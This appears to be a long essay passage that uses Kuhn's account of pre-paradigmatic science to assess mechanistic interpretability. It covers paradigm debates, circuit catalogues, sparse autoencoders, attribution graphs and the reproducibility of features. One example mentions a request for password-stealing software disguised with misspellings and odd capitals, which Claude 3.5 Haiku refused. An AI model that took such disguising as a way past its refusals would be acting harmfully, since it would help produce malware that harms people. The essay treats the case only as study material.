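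The catalogue does not clearly refute Kuhn, because he had excluded astronomy from his account of early fact-gathering and the Harvard astronomers already had a working physics of spectra. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown that each element has its own set of spectral lines, so the astronomers knew that the lines were worth recording and roughly what they meant. Without that physics, they might have thought the lines no more important than the twinkling of the stars.

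But Fleming and Cannon couldn't work out from the physics of 1890 how to sort the stars. They had a theory of what a spectral line is, but not of why the lines differ from star to star. This case fits well with Schuster's general point that researchers can use an instrument that relies on theory from one field to explore another. Kuhn tended to assume that an instrument relies on theory from the field being explored.

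The catalogue also left out a detail that later proved important, which was one of the faults Kuhn found in the old natural histories. In 1897 Antonia Maury, who also worked at Harvard, had marked stars with unusually narrow, sharp lines with the letter *c*. Cannon's scheme dropped the mark. The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung realised that these stars are extremely luminous, and in 1908 he complained to Harvard's director about the omission. He said it was like a zoologist finding out how whales differ from fish and continuing to classify them as fish.

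### What is left of the claim

People can choose sensibly which facts to collect without a theory of their subject if they have a condition worth varying, a classification worth imitating, or an instrument that somebody else understands. Kuhn underestimated how much these help, and his phrase "nearly random" is a bad description of what Du Fay, the naturalists and the Harvard astronomers did.

But historians remember these collections because they turned out well. Early in the nineteenth century, phrenologists collected hundreds of skulls and casts, compared them by an agreed scheme, and matched the bumps to character traits. Although they had a shared model and plenty of data, almost none of their correlations held up, because the bumps weren't relevant to character.

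Only part of Kuhn's claim holds up. Collectors can't tell from the collection alone which facts will matter to a later theory, even if they agree on a method. In 1901 nobody at Harvard could have proved whether the order of Cannon's letters or the sharpness of Maury's lines mattered more. The order turned out to reflect temperature, and the sharpness luminosity.

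## Is the study of circuits still without a paradigm?

Kuhn's remark about nearly random fact-gathering applies only to fields without a paradigm, so it applies to people who catalogue circuits only if they lack one. They disagree about whether they have one. Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic in 2020. Daniel Tan, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2024 that the field has candidates for a paradigm but no adequate one. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, held that the field has had a paradigm all along, borrowed from the study of brains, and that its current version is in crisis.

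### Small claims that could be wrong

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled Kuhn's immature sciences because researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. The last disagreement concerned them most. Researchers trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark, a standard test that scores every method, while those who study how people use computers wanted to test explanations on users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but a useful method can still give a false account of the network.

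"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed borrowing the standards of natural science. A researcher would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims about it that an experiment could refute. The paper suggested that few people did this because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. A circuit with a dozen features is more manageable, because researchers can test claims about it by editing weights. If the circuit is small enough, they can check some claims by mathematics alone. The drawback is that each claim covers very little of what the network does. The paper expressed the hope that researchers could eventually break claims about a network's overall behaviour down into claims about circuits.

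Olah and colleagues also made three general claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third. Kuhn would probably have approved, since he thought scientists learn more from a definite mistake than from confusion.

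The proposal solves only part of Kuhn's problem, because a researcher can test a claim without knowing whether it matters. Somebody in 1620 could have made many true and repeatable statements about the warmth of dung heaps. The general claims help more in choosing what to record. If the same features form in every vision network, for example, it makes sense to catalogue those first. But Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for this was anecdotal, since they had seen only a couple of simple features recur in several networks.

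Their essay said that the field had no paradigm, but the essay was itself a good candidate for one. It gave other people worked examples to imitate, left them many problems to solve, and attracted followers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah and the series of articles that this essay began, and say that the community still builds heavily on circuits.

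### Tan's three requirements

Tan was responding to a common hope that research on circuits will lead to a general theory of deep learning. He doubted that this could happen without a paradigm, by which he meant an overarching framework for thinking about a field. He repeated Kuhn's point that reasonable people without a paradigm can reach incompatible conclusions, and added that they may lack the right concepts to understand what they see.

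He illustrated this with a thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher. In it, part of a network tracks entropy, a physical quantity that rises when a gas gets hotter and also when two different gases mix. A researcher who had never heard of entropy would see this part become more active with heat, and later notice that it also responds to mixing. The researcher would probably catalogue it as having two unrelated meanings, like the neuron that responds to cats and cars, which would be wrong even though both observations were correct.

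Tan read Kuhn as saying that all research in a pre-paradigmatic field is just fact-gathering, mostly at random. This goes further than Kuhn did, since he allowed that rival schools could do directed research.

Tan set three requirements for a paradigm. There should be good reason to believe it, either because it explains the existing data very well or because it follows from other things people accept. It should apply accurately to many cases that look different. And later researchers should be able to build on it. He scored three candidates out of 5:

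| Candidate | Main idea | Reason to believe it | Generality | Use for later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | The computation of a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, can be written as a sum of simpler parts | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | Networks represent features as directions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition | Networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by overlapping their directions | 3 | 4 | 5 |

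The mathematical framework got almost full marks, but Tan thought it described networks at too low a level. He compared it to a complete account of an animal's chemistry, from which no one could learn whether the animal has goals.

Tan marked the linear representation hypothesis down because people mostly use it to explain results they already have. If a researcher looks for a direction that represents some property and doesn't find one, the hypothesis might be wrong, or she might have used a poor dataset or an unsuitable model. He was fairly confident that superposition is correct, but he didn't think the evidence ruled out other explanations for a neuron responding to several unrelated things.

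Tan's scores leave out what Kuhn cared about, which is whether a community adopts an achievement as its model. Franklin's theory would have scored lower on Tan's scale because of the repulsion it couldn't explain, but electricians adopted it anyway. By Kuhn's standard, superposition may be a stronger candidate for a paradigm than its scores suggest, because many researchers organised their work around it after 2022.

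### Sharkey's two waves

Sharkey first gave his argument as a talk at Google DeepMind, and warned readers that it was vague and partly subjective. He defines a paradigm broadly, as a distinct set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. He thinks the field has a paradigm in this sense, inherited from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and from connectionism, which tries to explain thinking using networks of simple units.

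The ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons came from these older fields. Many of the methods are also similar. Interpretability researchers look for the images that activate a neuron most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked in 1959 for what activated neurons in cats' brains. Interpretability researchers also switch off parts of a network, much as neuroscientists cool or burn small areas of a brain. The standards for a good result can be the same too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump.

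Sharkey then divides the field's history into two "waves", which he treats as small paradigms inside the large one. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so just finding some could be a contribution. The problem for this wave was that some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

The second wave began in 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues published a detailed study of superposition. Researchers soon adopted sparse dictionary learning. They train a second network, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list called a dictionary.

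Some of this work looks a lot like Kuhn's normal science. For example, the training procedure tended to make features appear weaker than they were, a problem researchers call shrinkage. Several groups proposed solutions in 2024. They could work on it without arguing about what a neural network is, and they could tell whether a solution worked.

Sharkey thinks that the second wave entered a crisis in 2025, because researchers had accumulated too many problems that they couldn't solve with its ideas. He lists these anomalies:

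- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to identify them or say where they end.
- Features are arranged in particular geometrical patterns, but the theory doesn't explain why.
- Small dictionaries miss some features, while the features in larger ones turn out not to be basic units.
- A feature often splits into several when researchers use a larger dictionary. A general feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its job.
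- It isn't clear what it means for one feature to be spread over several layers or components, and the partial solutions don't fit together.
- People who have tried to use dictionary features for practical tasks have had mixed results.

He thinks that a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues on practical tasks was the last straw for many people.

For Kuhn, an anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates. Splitting fits this description well, because if features are the basic units, a larger dictionary should find more of them and leave the old ones intact. The missing definition fits less well, since Kuhn thought scientists could share a paradigm without agreeing on definitions. In *Structure* he describes a chemist and a physicist who were asked whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes and the physicist said no, but each had learned how to use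 the word through training and practice. People who study features don't have such settled practices, so if they disagree about what a feature is, they may end up with different catalogues.

Sharkey hopes for a third wave based on *parameter decomposition*. Researchers split the network's weights, rather than a layer's activations, into parts that add up to the original weights. They look for parts that are each simple, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Sharkey argues that this method can't leave out any of the network's machinery, because the parts must add up to the whole.

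He cautioned that this wasn't yet a new wave, let alone a new paradigm. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) continued the work on language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and the team now thinks the method is more or less ready for larger models. But a third wave would also need other researchers to agree on the method, and so far they haven't.

### Is a bad paradigm still a paradigm?

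The researcher Adam Shai agreed with Sharkey that the field had inherited ideas from neuroscience, but he thought neuroscientists didn't have the right framework either. He also doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from the second wave. To show the similarity, he changed "parameter" to "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument and got an equally plausible case for what people were already doing. Sharkey replied that the method should resemble the second wave, since he and his colleagues had designed it to solve that wave's problems. But he said it would probably make ideas like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

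Shai then asked what difference it would make to researchers if Sharkey was right. Shai suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic really mean that it lacks a good paradigm. Sharkey said he wasn't sure his claim had many practical consequences. He might once have told interpretability researchers to read more neuroscience, but he didn't think this would have saved them a huge amount of time.

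The commenter TsviBT wanted a term for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Tan suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms. TsviBT still wanted a single word, because such fields have other things in common, including how people ought to do research in them.

In another reply under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, somebody trained in neuroscience questioned whether the field's ideas were inherited from neuroscience. Many of them date from between the 1960s and the 1990s, when neuroscience and AI were less separate, so they may belong to AI as much as to neuroscience. The commenter added that scientists in almost every field increase or decrease something to see what happens. This is a good objection, because if such a general method were enough to give a field a paradigm, hardly any field would lack one.

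Kuhn made an exception for fields like biochemistry that grew out of mature specialties. Sharkey's argument would be stronger if computational neuroscience were as mature as chemistry was when biochemistry emerged, but he says the field hasn't made a huge amount of progress. Interpretability researchers can use the borrowed ideas to decide what to look for, but the ideas come with little evidence that it is the right thing to look for.

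Kuhn granted in his 1969 postscript that even rival schools have paradigms of a kind, and Sharkey's broad definition fits that kind. A mature paradigm must also supply solvable puzzles. Shrinkage was one, but Sharkey's list of anomalies suggests that such puzzles were running out by 2025. He also accepts that people who view the field as part of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

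### Two communities with similar methods

If the field is pre-paradigmatic, it should contain something like Kuhn's rival schools. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that might qualify. One grew out of research on language processing, was publishing studies of the insides of language networks by 2016, and had its own workshop by 2018. The other, the mechanistic community, began with image networks and turned to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside language research and joined because they worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many of the language researchers never saw them.

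When the mechanistic researchers started publishing at academic conferences, people in the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods and ignoring years of relevant work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account of how the two groups developed separately, which is useful corroboration because Saphra and Wiegreffe came from the older community.

But these communities don't look much like Kuhn's rival schools. The electricians disagreed about what electricity was and concentrated on different effects. The two interpretability communities had similar goals and methods, and struggled to say how they differed. In a popular guide, the researcher Neel Nanda counted a technique for swapping activations as mechanistic, but not the well-known paper he credited with it. Another researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that the main difference seemed to be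 the authors' social networks.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the real disagreements among both mechanistic and language researchers have been over whether a correlation is enough to establish what a component does, and whether to look for simple features or complex groups of components. The mechanistic community repeated several arguments that the language researchers had already had.

This repetition is better evidence for Kuhn's diagnosis than the split is. He said each writer without a paradigm has to rebuild the subject from its foundations. If the language researchers had produced an achievement that everyone recognised, newcomers would have learned it at the start. Still, the mechanistic researchers might have missed the language researchers' work only because they read different websites.

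The two communities have since moved closer together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey that Saphra co-wrote, describes scattered groups converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Sharing a name doesn't mean that they agree about the work.

### Kuhn's criteria in 2026

Kuhn expected a field with a paradigm to have a shared achievement and agreed problems, and to have stopped arguing over fundamentals. The three positions compare with these criteria as follows:

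| Criterion | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Tan, 2024 | Sharkey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared achievement | None yet, but circuits could become one | The mathematical framework, though its level is too low | Ideas from neuroscience, then the work on superposition |
| Agreed problems | No agreement even on what to study | Superposition opens up many useful ones | Yes, within each wave |
| End to argument over fundamentals | No | No, since other explanations remain open | For some years after 2022, but not now |

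Work on circuits and superposition is still the closest thing to a shared achievement, but Barez and colleagues find that the field has divided into six research programmes. "Ambitious" researchers want a complete account of how a network computes its answers. "Pragmatic" ones choose tasks that might help make AI safe and use whatever works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the network, so they can hardly be using circuits as the model for their work. The other four programmes study how networks develop during training, predict and control behaviour through training, ask models to explain themselves, or automate the analysis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also describes a recent split between ambitious and pragmatic camps.

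The best evidence that researchers agree on problems is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint list by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several smaller organisations and universities including Harvard and MIT. Rival schools of electricians would have had trouble writing such a list together. However, people can agree that a problem is open without agreeing to work on it next or on what would solve it. The six programmes also measure success differently. For example, pragmatic researchers look at performance on their chosen tasks, while ambitious ones look at how faithfully an explanation matches the network.

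The field does worst on the third criterion. Barez and colleagues still treat as open the questions of what it means to understand a network mechanistically and whether researchers should expect only one correct description of a mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that the field lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) says that the field is arguably still pre-paradigmatic and that it has no coherent theory of when a finding in one model should hold in another.

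The 34 responses to a survey in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, mentioned 40 different methods. The number of methods probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the survey covered all kinds of explainability research, and scientists in a mature field may also use dozens of methods. The paper's more serious finding is that researchers have no consensus on what an explanation is.

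Researchers have also struggled to meet the natural-science standards that Olah and colleagues proposed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) evaluates four families of methods on whether they produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new results. None meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool of Sharkey's second wave, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. The comparison doesn't include circuits as a separate family, but many researchers now build circuits from features found by such tools.

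By Kuhn's 1962 criteria, the study of circuits still has no paradigm. But he also accepted that rival schools can have paradigms in a weaker sense. The field has several of these, and one of them guided a good deal of productive work for a few years.

### Facts or words?

Olah and colleagues, Tan and Sharkey disagree mainly about what "paradigm" means. Sharkey means the concepts, methods and standards that people actually use, while Tan means a framework good enough to build on. Olah and colleagues emphasize consensus. All of them think that the current ideas are inadequate and that researchers lack satisfactory basic definitions.

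Olah and colleagues group fields that never had a paradigm with fields whose paradigm is in crisis. Kuhn thought the two conditions were similar, but he said in *Structure* that disagreements in a crisis are smaller and more clearly defined. Sharkey's anomalies mostly fit that description, because they are specific problems with dictionaries and features. The split between ambitious and pragmatic researchers does not fit it, because they disagree about whether the field should try to understand networks completely. "Pre-paradigmatic" therefore describes the whole field better than "in crisis" does, although "in crisis" may be right for the people who work on dictionaries.

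Kuhn's phrase "nearly random" doesn't describe how people collect facts in either case. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has already decided to look for features that are active only occasionally and combine by simple addition. But if the network's features aren't like that, everyone who uses the same tool may miss the same things, and combining their catalogues wouldn't reveal the mistake. Early electricians similarly left out of their accounts that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

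## Do circuit catalogues have the faults Kuhn described?

Kuhn complained that the early natural histories mixed different kinds of facts together, left things out and included reports that couldn't be confirmed. He also thought their compilers mostly recorded whatever was easiest to get. Circuit researchers have much better apparatus than those compilers and can rerun a network as often as they like. Their catalogue still has all of these faults to some degree, though the researchers themselves found most of the evidence for them.

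### Four well-known entries

The curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 are among the most thoroughly checked entries. They interested Olah and colleagues partly because they lie between features nearly everyone accepts, such as edge detectors, and features many researchers doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The largest weights are easy to interpret, though many smaller ones are not. Simpler curve detectors excite a curve detector at each point along its preferred curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it.

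Induction heads occur in transformers, which process text in small pieces called *tokens*, usually words or parts of words. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its *attention pattern* is how much it draws on each earlier token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". An induction head attends to "Sally" because it came right after the earlier "Aunt", and this makes the model likely to write "Sally" next. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in 2021 in tiny transformers with two layers of attention heads and little else, which made the mathematics manageable. A year later Catherine Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave this way in dozens of transformers, though they had strong causal evidence only for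 small ones.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They chose this task because it involves real language and has a simple solution, which is to pick the name that appears only once. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop a final group from attending to "John", and the final group copies the remaining name. When the researchers replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

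An *attribution graph* maps the features that contributed to a single output on a single prompt and how strongly they influenced one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the model's neurons have several unrelated meanings, so the researchers couldn't map them directly. Instead, they trained a *replacement model* that imitates part of each layer, using a total of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They drew the graphs for the replacement model and then tested them by intervening in the original. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

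Other researchers have since extended the method. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator, and *ADAG* (2026) describes attribution graphs automatically.

### Why do researchers study these models and tasks?

Researchers keep returning to the same models and tasks partly because they are convenient. GPT-2 small is free and runs on an ordinary computer. Once Wang and colleagues had worked out its indirect-object circuit, other people could use that circuit to test new methods. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* was still measuring circuits on that task in September 2026. *ADAG* uses questions about capitals and arithmetic, which Anthropic's researchers had already studied in 2025. MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, covers only twelve of the 24 possible combinations of its four models and six tasks. *Slaying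 the Hydra* (2026) remarks that a rival method seems to have been developed mostly on that benchmark.

Geneticists made a similar choice when they studied fruit flies, which breed quickly and are cheap to keep. A shared test case lets people compare methods, and much of what geneticists learned from flies turned out to apply to other animals. So choosing convenient cases is a fault only if they are unlike the rest. Circuit researchers have a particular reason to worry about this, because if they prefer tasks with a simple solution, as Wang and colleagues did, their catalogue may make networks look simpler than they are.

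Addition has a very simple solution, but Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds numbers with many parallel rules of thumb, such as one for sums that end in 5 and another for sums near 50. This is partly reassuring, because choosing a simple task evidently doesn't force researchers to find a simple mechanism. But if the mechanism for addition is this messy, the mechanisms for tasks without a textbook method are probably messier.

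The people who draw attribution graphs also select cases after seeing how well the method worked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls its cases "a biased sample" and treats them as existence proofs, which is a good defence when the claim is about what a model can do. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" are active before it starts the line that ends in "rabbit". When the researchers suppress those features, it writes a line ending in "habit" instead. One such case is enough to show that the model sometimes plans ahead.

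The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Haiku wasn't planning in the others or whether their tools missed the features, so the results don't show how often the model plans. *DifFRACT* has a similar limitation. It uses 86 targets from its own case studies to check whether its graphs predict the image generator's behaviour, and it acknowledges that these targets are not an independent sample. Counts of the mechanisms in published graphs might depend more on the tools than on the models.

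The catalogue also puts different kinds of thing under one name, as Bacon's list of hot things did. The curve circuit consists of neurons and weights and applies to any image. The indirect-object circuit consists of whole attention heads and applies to one type of sentence. An attribution graph consists of features from a replacement model and applies to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "circuit" to mean many different things. They want to find circuits whose parts and connections are interpretable and hold for every input, and they say their own graphs fall short of this. Until researchers have such circuits, they can't simply add up the entries to get a picture of a whole network.

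### What do the methods leave out?

Ameisen and colleagues measured some of what their replacement models miss. The largest one for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the activity it was trained to imitate. They reduced the error to 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer language model. But after they removed the easiest test prompts, even that replacement produced the same next token as the original on only half of the rest.

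When the researchers draw a graph for a particular prompt, they add the missing activity back as *error nodes*. These influence the features, but nobody can interpret them. Sometimes error nodes dominate the graph. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and odd capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

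Error nodes are still an improvement on the early electricians' reports, which left out the bouncing chaff, because an error node marks a gap and shows how large it is.

The omission of attention patterns is more like the omission of the bounce. The March 2025 method takes these patterns as given and doesn't explain how they form. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph shows only that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but nothing in the graph marks that this step is missing. Researchers had understood this step since 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a regression here. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads from option B to the answer "B" without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct.

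They published these failures, and four months later Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. By 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offered a public version of circuit tracing that included attention. Circuit researchers noticed this omission and started to correct it within months, while electricians took decades to recognise the bounce as repulsion.

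Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a feature can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. The Anthropic team found this circuit by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. That worked because they could guess which comparison to make, but they don't yet have a general way to find the important inactive features among tens of millions.

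Researchers leave out more when they turn a graph into an explanation. By default they keep about a tenth of its nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. They then group similar features by hand and name each group, and the names can be wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on every sum in the range they studied. Nobody can check a feature labelled "harmful requests" on every possible input. But the researchers also publish interactive versions of their graphs, so other people can look for details that the simplified diagrams omit.

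### Can anybody confirm the entries?

A researcher can repeat an observation many times and still misunderstand it. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave an example in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting.

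The remaining 385 transistors affected only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". That label would have been wrong, because a transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and isn't specific to any game. Other laboratories could have replicated the result without discovering the error.

Interpretability researchers have a good reply, because they can do more than disable parts. When the Anthropic team swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as they expected. A machine can break in many ways, but it is unlikely to produce a predicted answer by accident. The team also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions.

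Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly by switching off features in the original model and comparing each feature's actual effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The graphs' predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers after an intervention, but much worse for effects many layers later.

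#### One network, thousands of explanations

Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the chip's design. Nobody has a design for a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead checked for rival explanations, using networks small enough that they could search through every possible circuit.

The researchers trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They then cut the network down in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

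An invented example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose that two neurons, *h* and *g*, receive the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

$$h=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad g=\max(0,\;2x_1+2x_2-1)$$

The network's output is 3*h* − 2*g*, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| Inputs | *h* | *g* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

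To interpret the neurons, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". If *h* is on at 1 or more and *g* is on only at 3, then *h* computes OR and *g* computes AND. The output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But if *h* is on only at 2 and *g* is on at 1 or more, then *h* computes AND and *g* computes OR, and the output is still XOR. Both interpretations fit every number in the table, but they differ on what each neuron computes.

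An intervention can settle the matter here. We give the network one 0 and one 1, but set *h* to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If *h* means AND, the output should change to 0. If *h* means OR, the output should still count as a 1, because OR was already true. The actual output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as a 1, so *h* means OR.

Méloux and colleagues found that interventions don't always show which algorithm a network uses. They took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons in their network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found such groups for both algorithms, and could match the algorithms to the neurons in 159 ways in total.

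The problem got worse in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one interpretation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers say the problem might not carry over. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns an enormous number of tasks, so it might have fewer valid explanations too. But the researchers saw no significant further drop beyond four tasks, so learning more tasks may not help much.

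They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Electricians made progress with both the one-fluid and two-fluid theories of electricity, but they knew that they had two theories. Someone reading about a published circuit usually can't tell how many other circuits would have passed the same tests.

#### Features from random networks

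Researchers who catalogue features often use a language model to describe each one, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score shows that the network learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random numbers in place of the learned weights.

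In many settings, the features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for large ones. In a control test, a trained model received a fresh random code each time a word appeared, so that no word looked the same twice, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good description can't be evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or amplify structure that is already in the text. They don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. Features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, while those in random models tend to stay tied to one or a few words. The usual scores don't detect this difference.

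#### Features that don't come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried the simplest kind of replication in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. Two runs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 42% for a much smaller model. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in no other run.

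Many features that appeared only once had good descriptions, so a researcher would have no obvious reason to leave them out of a catalogue. Some older types of autoencoder gave more consistent results, but bigger dictionaries gave less consistent ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the network uses.

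Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. This doesn't refute the 30% for Llama, because GPT-2 is a much smaller model and their dictionaries were smaller too. More importantly, they found that the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing these did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

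They also found that the unstable features in each run cover much the same region of the network's activity, but divide it up differently. Other people can therefore confirm the region, but not an individual unstable feature. A circuit that depends on stable features should be easier to confirm than one that depends on unstable ones, but readers can't tell which kind a circuit is from a catalogue that records only one run.

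#### Replications

The circuit a researcher records can also depend on the method. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* ranks a model's connections by importance, keeps the top ones and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. On the indirect-object task, one ranking method scored 0.87 and another −0.97 on the same model. A circuit recorded without the name of its ranking method would be almost as hard to check as Bacon's report about warm water.

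Some entries have held up well. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, and the evidence for induction heads comes from dozens of transformers. Researchers outside Anthropic can at least build the apparatus. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes some of them building their own replacement model, with 589,824 features, for a 12-layer network. In 2026 Neuronpedia listed an early version of a tool for replicating interpretability papers.

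Some researchers also warn readers about weak entries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. Bacon similarly wanted his compilers to mark doubtful reports.

### Is visible structure good evidence?

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers in a young field should sometimes trust what they can see more than what they can measure. People in a mature field know what the standard measurements mean, but interpretability researchers can measure a quantity carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, a training technique looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features. The study of random networks supports their argument, since the score for descriptions was a poor guide to what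 a network had learned.

They propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. One example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells under a microscope. Another is the weights between curve detectors, which themselves form curves and rotate with the orientation a neuron detects. They think such a pattern is good evidence even if the researcher picked it from hundreds of dull ones, because choosing from noise wouldn't turn up anything so elaborate.

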